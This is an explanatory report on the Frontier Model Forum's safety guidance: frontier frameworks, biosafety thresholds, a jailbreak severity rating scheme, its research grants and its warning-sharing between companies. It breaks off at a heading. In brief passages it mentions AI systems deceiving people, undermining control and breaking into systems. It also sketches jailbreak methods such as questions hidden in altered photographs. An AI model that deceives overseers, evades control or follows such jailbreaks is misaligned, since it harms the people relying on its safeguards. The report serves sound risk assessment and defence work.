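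The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) holds discussions among experts and then writes up what they agree on. For a December 2024 brief that classifies tests of models' biological abilities, it took input from its members' experts and from outside specialists in AI and biology. It aimed to "document and build a preliminary consensus". The FMF's texts mostly document what companies already think, rather than persuading some of them to change.

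Papers about biological threats get an extra check because they could give someone ideas for causing harm. The Frontier Model Forum promises on its *AI-Bio Workstream* page to publish such material only after careful review by experts in the field.

The FMF reveals less than PAI now does about who contributed to its guidance. Its brief on biosafety thresholds mentions discussions with people from academia, industry and government but does not name them. Readers therefore cannot tell how many outsiders took part or whether any disagreed.

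### How a risk leads to a safeguard

Between April and August 2025 the FMF published four technical reports on frontier AI frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had published the first of these policies in late 2023, when the research organisation METR also wrote an introduction to the idea. By June 2025 all six FMF members had one. This history, which comes from the FMF itself, makes its annual report's claim to a "key role" in pioneering frameworks seem exaggerated.

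A developer starts by deciding which risks belong in its framework. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), frameworks are especially useful for risks with four features:

- the model adds to the danger that existing tools, such as search engines, already pose;
- the harm could be severe for many people or cost tens of billions of dollars;
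- there is a credible path from the model to the harm, even if it is an unlikely one;
- the harm could be instantaneous or irreversible.

A model that makes biased loan decisions could hurt many people, but the harm builds up gradually and a bank can correct it. This risk would probably fail the last test, and the developer would handle it under its ordinary risk policies.

To identify risks, developers use threat modelling, a method from cybersecurity and national security. They can start with a disaster, such as a biological weapons attack, and ask how a model might help someone cause it. Or they can start with what the model can do and ask how someone might misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining the two approaches. Developers also draw on forecasts, expert surveys and tabletop exercises, in which people act out how a crisis might unfold.

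The FMF's own work concentrates on the risks of weapons and cyberattacks. It sees agreement forming on those two areas and on a third, autonomous behaviour, such as a system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. But in June 2025 it claimed only that every member's framework covered at least two of the three.

The developer then sets a capability threshold for each risk. One of Meta's examples is "PhD level proficiency in biology", if it could help someone make a biological weapon. When a model reaches the threshold, the developer must decide whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough to deploy the model or keep training it. The FMF favors this "if-then" structure because developers don't have to add protections until a model is dangerous enough to require them.

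Developers test a model to find out whether it has reached the threshold. They can use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, or ask experts to try to get dangerous help from the model. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with the model's help and another without it, and the difference between their results measures how much the model adds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) presents these methods as "a snapshot of current practices". The Forum says some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it.

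If the model is over the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes controls that the Forum's members use or are still researching, and the known limitations of those controls. Several controls can work together, as in Anthropic's protections against cyber misuse of its Claude Fable 5 model. Anthropic trains the model to behave safely, restricts access, monitors use, and runs classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

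The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives three reasons for a developer to have outsiders check its results. They can confirm what the developer found, test its safety claims by a different method, or supply expertise it lacks. They might examine either the model's dangerous abilities or its safeguards, so their check need not come last. Because the Forum recommends these checks only "where appropriate", a company that never allowed one could still claim to follow the report.

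### What the reports leave to each company

The most important open question is what a developer should compare its model with. It could use the tools people had at a fixed date, such as 2023. This standard is stable, but a careful developer may fall behind rivals that accept more risk. Or it could count only the marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds to what people can already do. The FMF warns that marginal comparisons can lead to "risk creep". If ten new models each raise the risk of an attack by 5% over the last one, the risk ends up 63% higher, even if every developer stays below its own threshold.

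By June 2025, the six members differed on what to compare a model's risk against and on how other developers' conduct should affect their own safeguards. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before taking safeguards into account. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft compared a model with existing tools. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival had released a similar system without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm and announce it publicly, and it would have to stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic had a similar clause, which included a promise to push for regulation. Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

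These clauses create a collective action problem, since each company's precautions depend partly on what its competitors do. Industry-led bodies exist to solve this kind of problem. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that the baseline question "would benefit from harmonized practices", but it does not choose a baseline. It mentions one possible approach, in which developers commit to standards at least as strict as the industry's current level and share enough information about their safeguards to allow comparison. That would stop a company from falling behind the others on safety, but it would not raise the level for all of them.

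The reports also leave open how much risk is acceptable. The FMF writes that the acceptable level depends on society's values and that setting it needs public debate and "diverse stakeholder input". But outsiders have no vote in the FMF, and each company decides for itself until someone organises a wider debate.

### One biosafety threshold in six versions

In May 2025 the FMF published a brief on the threshold for biological weapons. A threshold can be based on computing power, risk or capabilities. The computing power used to train a model is easy to count but is a poor guide to what the model can do. Estimating the probability and size of an attack would measure risk directly, but nobody can do so reliably. Most developers therefore use capabilities as a compromise.

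The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that the members' frameworks share a core threshold, which it calls "non-expert uplift". A model crosses this threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. The table shows the nearest equivalent in each framework as of May 2025, with some comparisons taken from the June report.

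| Company | Whom the model helps | How much it helps | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | "Material uplift" towards reliably making and using a weapon | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | "Significantly assist" in obtaining, making or using a weapon | Online resources of 2023 |
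| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | "Substantial increase" in the ability to cause mass casualties | Not stated in the threshold |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Enough to succeed at complex chemical and biological work | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
| Microsoft | A low-skilled actor | "Significantly lowers the barriers" to a known threat | Tools and information currently available |
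| OpenAI | A novice with basic technical training | "Meaningful" help in creating a known threat | Tools of 2021 |

All six companies worry about much the same event, but they could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a new model helps novices as much as a rival's model that has been on sale for six months. It may cross OpenAI's threshold because it helps much more than the tools of 2021 did, but it may not count as a new danger on Meta's measure because it adds nothing to what people can already buy. The companies' risk levels also differ. Serious help to a novice makes a model "Critical" at Microsoft but only "High" at OpenAI, which reserves "Critical" for more extreme abilities.

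The FMF acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant" and that companies must use their own judgement, which makes their results hard to compare. It suggests that agreeing on a definition "may be useful". Without one, a company under pressure to release a model can decide that the help the model gives is real but not significant.

The brief is more specific about evidence. No single test can settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, so the FMF advises developers to combine several. They should look at whether the model does any of the following much better than the other resources available:

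- generate or judge ideas for a biological threat through expert-level reasoning;
- help someone acquire materials and equipment;
- help with designing a weapon, for example by troubleshooting lab work;
- help with releasing it;
- carry out biological research on its own.

The FMF does not say how many of these abilities a model must have to cross the threshold. It also cautions that information alone may not be enough to build a weapon, because a novice still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. Crossing the threshold is therefore mainly a reason for further assessment or safeguards.

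The only threshold that all the companies shared concerned low-skilled actors. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had additional thresholds, some of which covered models that help trained scientists create something new and more dangerous. Fewer people could use that kind of help, but the resulting weapon could be much worse.

### Who may see the test results

A company that tests a model for biological risks has to decide how much to publish. Detailed results help outsiders check the company's conclusions, but they can also create an information hazard, in which the published facts help someone do harm. A publication can also create an attention hazard by alerting malicious people to an idea they might not have pursued.

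The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) proposes three tiers of disclosure. Developers would share some information with the public, share some only within trusted networks of experts and keep the rest private. A company might, for example, publish the kind of test it ran, show the questions to biosecurity specialists and keep the model's most dangerous answers to itself. The Forum allows wider sharing only when there is high confidence that it is justified.

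That caution makes sense for instructions that could help someone make a weapon. But it also protects weak testing from criticism, because a company can keep an embarrassing result private on the same grounds as a dangerous one, and the public cannot tell the difference. The middle tier helps only if some of the trusted experts are independent of the company.

Public reporting still varied after the brief came out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published for leading models in spring 2025. These were among the most detailed in the industry, yet each contained useful information that the other two lacked. The companies had only weeks or months to act on the FMF's advice, so the comparison is better evidence of their starting point than of the brief's effect.

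### The Fable 5 suspension

The FMF's Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats grew out of a problem that one member faced in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*). Fable 5 soon became unavailable. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* attributes the US government's intervention to an alleged narrow jailbreak that worked only for certain cyber tasks. By 1 July the government had lifted its export controls on the two models, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide.

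The seriousness of a jailbreak depends on what it unlocks. Many cyber skills are useful to both attackers and defenders, and Fable 5's classifiers sort requests into four categories. They should always block clearly harmful work such as ransomware. Until Anthropic can better control who has access, they also block high-risk tasks that security professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a client's system to test it. They allow many lower-risk requests, and they should allow ordinary defensive work such as fixing known flaws. Because Anthropic set a wide safety margin, the classifiers also block some harmless requests. A jailbreak might therefore unlock ransomware or only a task that Anthropic blocked as a precaution.

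Anthropic said the incident had shown that the industry lacked a consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks (Quartz, 2026). At the start of July it published a draft severity scale, which it had begun developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies in Glasswing, its cybersecurity partnership. The three named companies all belong to the FMF, but the work began outside the forum.

Anthropic's draft rates jailbreaks on how much they add to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into a working attack and how easily an attacker can find them. The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it, except that a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools stops at CJS-0.

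Anthropic had an obvious interest in such a scale. The government had reportedly acted over a narrow jailbreak, and breadth is one of the factors that raise a score, so narrow jailbreaks will tend to rate lower. That interest does not make the scale wrong, because a jailbreak that works on almost any request is clearly more dangerous than one that works on a single task, if both give an attacker equally powerful help. An early ChatGPT jailbreak, "Do Anything Now", was of the broad kind, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. But who wrote the scale matters when a company and a government disagree about how serious an incident is.

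### How the Jailbreak Rating Framework works

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) released version 1.0 of its own jailbreak rating framework in autumn 2026, as Kumari reported in *Explained* on 9 November. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* carries statements of support from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta is the only member without one, though the FMF gives no sign that Meta objected.

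The Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the framework to CVSS, the common scoring system for software flaws, and describes the FMF's version as strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. An assessor scores a jailbreak from zero to three in each of four categories. Capability gain and capability scope measure its severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely someone is to use it.

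In a hypothetical case, a security researcher finds a jailbreak for a model and reports it privately to the developer. What the jailbreak allows matters here, not how it works. The table shows how Tom's Hardware describes the lowest and highest scores, along with a plausible score for this case.

| Category | 0 points | 3 points | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Similar to the model without safeguards | The model finds some flaws that other tools miss, but does worse than it would without safeguards: **2** |
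| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign | It works on many programs, but only for finding flaws: **1** |
| Ease of deployment | An expert must keep steering the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort | The user needs some skill and must often correct the model: **1** |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | The researcher needed several weeks and an ordinary account: **1** |

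Severity comes to three points and likelihood to two, for a total of five out of 12. The framework converts the scores into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. Tom's Hardware does not give the totals that separate one rating from the next. Five points would suggest a rating below the middle of the range, but the two points for capability gain might raise it.

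If the researcher posts the jailbreak online, ease of discovery rises to three and the total to seven, although the jailbreak unlocks nothing new. If another developer releases a model six months later that finds the same flaws for anyone who asks, attackers can do as much harm as before, but the jailbreak no longer adds to it. Capability gain therefore falls to zero, which drops the overall rating to the lowest level, however easy the jailbreak is to find and use.

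A security team with limited time should fix the jailbreaks that add most to the danger, but the moving comparison has a weakness, which the FMF described in 2025 as risk creep. As models in general become better at hacking, the same ability earns fewer points, so ratings could stay low while the overall danger grows. Anthropic's draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have rated highly, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects it. The FMF stresses that a jailbreak rated zero may still be harmful and that a company should deal with it through its ordinary policies.

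Another assessor might score the invented case differently. Finding flaws in many programs could earn two points for scope, and "some skill" could earn two for deployment. The total would then be seven on the same facts. The FMF plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. It is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and, according to Tom's Hardware, advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

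Companies need some way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. AI Frontiers cites research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. But the FMF's announcement sets no deadline for fixing a critical jailbreak and does not require companies to tell anyone about it. A shared rating would at least make it easier for outsiders to ask why a company had not fixed a serious jailbreak.

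### Other guidance from 2026

The rest of the FMF's work in 2026 responds to new model capabilities. Its February report, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), applies the framework approach to hacking. It notes that every member now treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that thresholds for them are hard to set and test. The FMF's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page lists common approaches to these thresholds as a goal.

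A June 2026 brief covers security practices for AI agents, and a July brief covers testing in several languages for weapons and cyber risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, published on 31 July 2026, describes a gap in the usual tests. An agent and a specialised biological tool may each look safe when a developer tests them separately, but the agent can plan and run a complicated project with the tool's help. Developers who test only the model could miss this danger. Other 2026 briefs discuss incident reporting and the copying of models through their outputs.

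### Whether the guidance sets a minimum

Most of the FMF's guidance describes what its members already do. The reports on frameworks set out a sensible order of work without specifying how many tests a company must run, how well its safeguards must perform or when it must bring in an outsider. The threshold in the biosafety brief comes from the members' existing policies, so every member could endorse it without changing its own policy.

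This probably reflects how the FMF works. Companies can quickly agree on an accurate description of their practices, but a minimum that one of them does not meet would create a dispute. Descriptions still help a developer writing its first framework see how six others have done it, and they let a critic ask why a company leaves out a step that the rest take. In August 2025, METR went a little further and published a sample framework with wording that a developer could copy, though it did not present the sample as an ideal (METR, 2025).

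The Jailbreak Rating Framework is less purely descriptive, since it proposes that companies replace their own ways of judging jailbreaks with a common one. It standardizes measurement but doesn't set a safety standard, so two companies could give a jailbreak the same rating and respond to it in entirely different ways.

### Seoul, the EU and American standards

In May 2024, 16 companies, including all six current FMF members, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to assess their models' risks throughout development and deployment, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and explain how they would keep their models below those thresholds. If they could not, they would not develop or deploy the model. They also promised to assign responsibility for this work internally, be open with the public about it, and explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in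 assessing risks. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The Seoul commitments influenced the FMF's guidance, which came too late to be their source. When the companies signed them, the FMF had published only two briefs, one on red teaming and one on measuring computing power. Its first brief on the parts of a safety framework followed in November 2024. Its brief on thresholds came out on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, which was too late to help most companies write a framework. The FMF describes the parts of a framework as "in line with" the Seoul commitments, and its reports explain how companies might carry those commitments out.

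The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach in its chapter on safety and security. METR's sample framework, based mainly on that chapter, moves from identifying risks to analysing them and then deciding whether they are acceptable. Experts were still drafting the code when the FMF published its early briefs, so they could have used the briefs. But the resemblance is weak evidence that they did, because the Seoul commitments and the companies' own frameworks were also public. All the public comments the FMF lists went to American bodies.

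In the United States, the FMF has tried to influence official standards. It became a founding member of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium in February 2024. Later that year it commented on the standards agency NIST's draft guidance for managing the misuse of powerful models, and responded to the institute's questions about chemical and biological models. In September 2025 it commented on NIST's outline for a standard on testing and evaluating AI. These comments don't show whether NIST adopted the FMF's advice.

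The White House finalised its own voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in early August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The FMF had published its report on cyber risks almost six months earlier, but the government had a more obvious reason to act, because AI agents had broken into companies' systems only weeks before.

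## How the Frontier Model Forum funds outside research

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) also pays outsiders to develop the kinds of tests its guidance describes, mainly through the AI Safety Fund. The fund gives grants to universities, non-profits and specialist firms.

### Who pays into the fund

The fund dates from October 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The FMF's four founding companies contributed to it along with four philanthropic donors: Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Amazon and Meta, which joined the FMF later, are not listed as donors.

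The FMF first described the fund as worth more than $10 million, but in its annual report it describes the fund as a $12 million initiative. It has not explained the difference. It was still using the older figure in August 2026, so $12 million may be a more exact count of the same money. The FMF also does not break the fund down by donor, so outsiders cannot tell how much comes from the companies whose models the grantees test.

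### The two rounds of grants

The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the AI Safety Fund at first. It began awarding grants in April 2024 to researchers it had approached, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Twelve recipients shared $4 million, an average of about $333,000 each. They worked on biosafety tests, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities and ways to identify deceptive behaviour by AI.

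The fund would pay only for research on models that companies had already deployed, which excluded unreleased models such as the OpenAI prototype that broke into an Australian government portal in 2026. Outsiders could hardly have studied unreleased models without the developer's help, but the fund was well placed to ask for that help because four developers were among its donors.

The AI Safety Fund let researchers apply for its second round of grants. *RFP* (2024), its call for biosecurity proposals, offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects lasting up to a year. It suggested topics such as whether a model could help someone hide a weapons project from normal oversight, and how to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that users cannot recover it. Evaluators would judge proposals on eight criteria, including feasibility, the team's record and the likely practical effect on safety.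 The fund also asked for proposals on cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

The FMF announced the 11 winners on 11 December 2025. They received more than $5.2 million in total, or about $473,000 each. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the following projects, described here in plainer words:

| Recipient | Project |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by AI agents without looking inside the model |
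| California Institute of Technology | AI that detects biological threats involving protein mimics |
| Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biosecurity risks |
| FAR.AI | Measuring the gap between a model's safety and what adversaries can do |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of many AI agents |
| Morgan State University | How well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools |
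| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and an uplift study on "ICS", probably industrial control systems |
| SecureBio | Whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate systems made up of several language models |

The fund had received more than 100 proposals, and about one in ten succeeded. None of the titles refers to synthetic content, although it was one of the four subjects. The biosecurity applicants had waited almost 11 months since their deadline of 20 January 2025, which is a long time for one-year projects about current models. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in the meantime.

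### The Virology Capabilities Test

The fund's best-known grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, developed the test with researchers from the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. Dozens of virologists contributed questions.

The VCT asks a model to work out why an experiment has failed, whereas many older tests ask for textbook facts. A typical question describes a virus, the cells it is growing in, the conditions and what has gone wrong, and asks for the most likely cause. At publication, the test had 322 questions, which combine text with images such as microscope photographs. SecureBio wanted to test practical knowledge that laboratory workers usually learn from experienced colleagues and that a web search would not turn up.

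To get a human baseline, the researchers gave virologists questions from their own specialities and let them use the internet. The virologists averaged 22.1%. The table shows their score beside those of several models, as Chow reported them in Time in April 2025 (*AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*).

| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 22.1% |
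| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | 26.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% |

*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 beat 94% of the virologists when compared with each one on the same questions. But it still got more than half of the test wrong. A beginner might waste a week following a bad answer that a virologist might notice.

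The researchers had sent their results to the main developers months earlier. OpenAI told Time that it had added protections against biological misuse to its newest models. Anthropic had published its models' scores but did not propose specific safeguards in response, and Google declined to comment. xAI, which is not an FMF member and did not pay into the fund, published a risk framework that acknowledged the research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework, apparently xAI's, that lists the VCT among its benchmarks, which suggests that xAI uses the test.

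The scores in the table are now well out of date, but developers still use the VCT. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI reports testing a new open-weight model on the text-only part. The company puts the full test at 279 questions, so recent scores may not be directly comparable with those from 2025.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a newer SecureBio benchmark, gives a better idea of what models could do by 2026. It tested eight models on three tasks: designing DNA fragments, getting a DNA order past safety screening, and programming a laboratory robot. Every model that attempted a task beat the median human expert on it. On the screening task, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 78%, while the experts averaged 22%. Several OpenAI and Anthropic models refused to attempt that task. The results probably overstate the models' advantage, because all three tasks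 involved writing code and the experts, 9 to 13 per task, could not use their usual design tools.

It is unclear how much of the VCT the fund paid for, because the FMF says only that the fund "supported" the test. An average first-round grant would have been about $333,000, and three other institutions supplied researchers, so the VCT should not be credited to the fund alone. The fund's connection with ABC-Bench is even weaker. SecureBio won a second-round grant on a similar subject, but Liu and colleagues name other funders, and Anthropic was already using tasks from the benchmark in May 2025.

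### From test scores to the laboratory

A high VCT score does not show that a model can help a beginner do laboratory work. The FMF also funded a trial to test this, with the non-profit Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five harmless tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

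Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, but this difference could have been chance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a small disadvantage) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

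The trial is a useful check on the VCT because the researchers chose the models partly for their scores on it and similar tests. The VCT's questions are written in technical language by virologists, who know which details matter. Beginners often don't know the terms or which details to include, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

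But the result does not show that the danger is small, because so few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. The models also date from mid-2025, and people may have become better at using them since then.

### The bacterial benchmark

Nemesys Insights, a research firm, used another grant to build the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework. It contains about 1,000 prompts, organised around the steps needed to cause harm with bacteria. Developers can use it to see which steps a model helps with most and put their safeguards there.

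Nemesys finished the framework in early 2025. In June, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) said in *Latest from the FMF* that it was holding back the prompts until a review had checked whether publishing them could help an attacker. It repeated this in its annual report. A first paper on the framework's design did come out in 2025, and *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI systems for biology, cites it.

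### What changed when the FMF took over

In June 2025 the fund's independent manager, the Meridian Institute, announced that it was winding down its operations, and the FMF began managing the fund itself instead of appointing another independent manager.

Under Meridian, the fund told applicants that it was "independent of its funders" and that criticising those funders would not rule out a grant. Applicants also had to follow a conflict-of-interest policy. When the FMF announced the second round, it mentioned a "rigorous review process" but did not name the reviewers or repeat the promise of independence. It is not clear who ranked the biosecurity proposals, because applicants submitted them while Meridian was in charge and the FMF made the awards in November 2025.

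Before June 2025, a researcher who wanted to check whether Google and OpenAI keep the promises in their safety frameworks would have applied to an outside manager for funding. Now she would apply to the FMF, whose six directors all work for its member companies, including Google and OpenAI. The FMF might well fund her, but she might also decide not to apply. Judging by their titles, none of the second-round projects examines how a company behaves. This is not necessarily the FMF's doing, because the biosecurity call had already limited applicants to technical research.

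Some grantees also have a reason to stay on good terms with the FMF. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights each won a second-round grant after completing their benchmarks. Delivering the promised work was a good reason to fund them again, but a small organisation that relies on repeat grants may hesitate to offend its funder.

The VCT is the best evidence that grantees can publish unwelcome results. SecureBio and its partners reported that products from three of the fund's four corporate donors outperformed virologists at potentially dangerous work. But Meridian still managed the fund then, and the FMF has yet to show that it would allow grantees the same freedom.

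The wet-lab trial gives some idea of how the FMF behaves as a direct funder. The FMF had promised that an independent advisory board would decide whether and when to release the results. The board's ten members included Meserole, for the FMF, and a representative of Sentinel Bio. Staff from all six member companies helped design or run the study. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design. They registered their main measure in advance and kept the people assessing the results from knowing who had used AI. These precautions make it hard for a funder to influence a result. They would not have stopped the board from delaying or withholding it, but the board authorised publication.

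### Who may see the results

In April 2024 the fund promised to publish research results on its website. Its biosecurity call favoured open-source licences but let applicants argue for restricted access if open publication could cause harm or compromise privacy. Every applicant also needed a plan for handling unexpected, potentially dangerous discoveries. Nothing in the call allowed donors to block publication, although winners also had to sign a separate grant agreement.

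Both biology benchmarks fall under the exception for harmful material. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get the VCT's questions, while the bacterial prompts were still under review at the end of 2025. Restricting both makes sense, and keeping questions private also stops developers from training models on the answers. But the FMF does not say who reviews the bacterial prompts. If member companies take part, they can influence who sees a test of their own products.

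### How large the fund is and what is left

The FMF's fund is small compared with what a single company can give. It raised $12 million from four companies and four philanthropic donors combined, while OpenAI alone gave £5.6 million (roughly $7 million) to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). That gift is separate from what OpenAI spends on its own safety staff. The Alignment Project has £27 million in total and received more than 800 applications in its first round.

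The two rounds of the AI Safety Fund used at least $9.2 million, which leaves no more than $2.8 million of the $12 million. The remainder is probably less than $2 million, because Meserole wrote in the annual report that the FMF had allocated more than $10 million through the fund. Management costs or grants outside the two rounds might explain the difference between the $9.2 million and the $10 million. With $2 million, the FMF could pay for about four more projects of the size it funded in the second round.

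The FMF plans to spend what is left on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security. Its list of publications up to September 2026 shows no new grants and no third round since the December 2025 announcement. Because the biosecurity call limited projects to a year, results from the second round should begin to appear around the end of 2026.

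## How companies share warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) publishes its guidance and lists the research it funds, but its members' warnings to one another are not public. A company that discovers a new way to get dangerous help from a chatbot has good reason to tell its competitors privately, because publishing the method would also reveal it to attackers.

### The agreement of March 2025

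On 28 March 2025 the FMF announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about frontier AI risks. It had spent about a year settling the scope and the legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members may share:

- vulnerabilities, which are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or tampered training data;
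- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including who is responsible and what technical traces they leave;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons, hacking skills or the ability to act autonomously.

The agreement is voluntary and covers only the severe risks the FMF focuses on. A jailbreak that helps someone write fraudulent emails would probably fall outside it. The FMF has not published the agreement's text.

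Before the companies signed, the FMF had tried a simpler approach. It briefed members on lessons from OpenAI's published reports on malicious users and from several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published, and it helped to notify researchers at the other companies.

The rules on using shared information are clearer than the rules on sending it. In a brief of 12 May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum listed nine permitted uses, all of which must serve safety or security. They include better threat detection, safety tests, stronger safeguards and repairs to a company's own systems. If Google learns that a rival's model has a worrying new skill, it may build a test for that skill but may not use the information to design a competing product. This limit is hard to enforce because engineers cannot forget what they have read. The permitted uses even include creating training data from a warning, provided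 the data addresses a known safety gap.

### Following one warning

The FMF has not described the route a warning takes, so this invented case combines the published rules with ordinary company practice. Suppose a tester at Amazon finds that questions hidden in altered photographs get Amazon's model to explain laboratory steps it should refuse to discuss. The trick might well work on other companies' models.

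The tester first has to realise that people outside Amazon need to know about the problem. She could easily treat it as a local bug and ask a colleague to fix it, and then nobody outside the company would learn of it.

If she does raise it, someone at Amazon checks that the agreement covers it. A jailbreak that gets a model to give dangerous biological information clearly qualifies. Lawyers then consider whether the example reveals too much about Amazon's model and whether sharing it is legal. The FMF says its system protects intellectual property and complies with competition law. But a cautious lawyer could still hold the warning back because of the legal uncertainty that Meserole raised with Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026).

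Amazon then sends the warning through the FMF's secure channel. The FMF has not said whether its staff check or rank warnings, whether every member receives every warning, or whether the sender can stay anonymous.

A safety team at Google can try the photographs on Gemini. If the trick works, Google can add similar pictures to its tests and train its filters to catch them. But a team busy with a launch may leave the warning for a month. The published rules don't require a recipient to test a warning, fix the problem or reply, and they set no deadline.

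Companies outside the FMF receive nothing. If xAI's model has the same weakness, an attacker can simply use that one.

### What members have shared so far

In its February 2026 progress update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also reported using the agreement to develop test data on dual-use prompts, which are questions that a legitimate scientist or an attacker might ask, and guidance on how models should answer them. In May it added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it did not describe any.

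Neither the update nor the Frontier Model Forum's annual report gives the number of warnings sent, how many members sent them, how quickly recipients acted or how many flaws they fixed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the FMF's channel carries five warnings a year or 500. It makes sense to keep individual warnings secret, but a yearly total would not help an attacker.

Meserole told Congress that such channels should favour meaningful information over volume. One good warning can be more useful than a hundred trivial ones, so a count of warnings alone could mislead. The FMF could instead publish how many warnings led a member to change something.

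The FMF plans to try sharing with other frontier AI companies first. It also wants to build channels to governments "as needed", and to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish.

### Adversarial distillation

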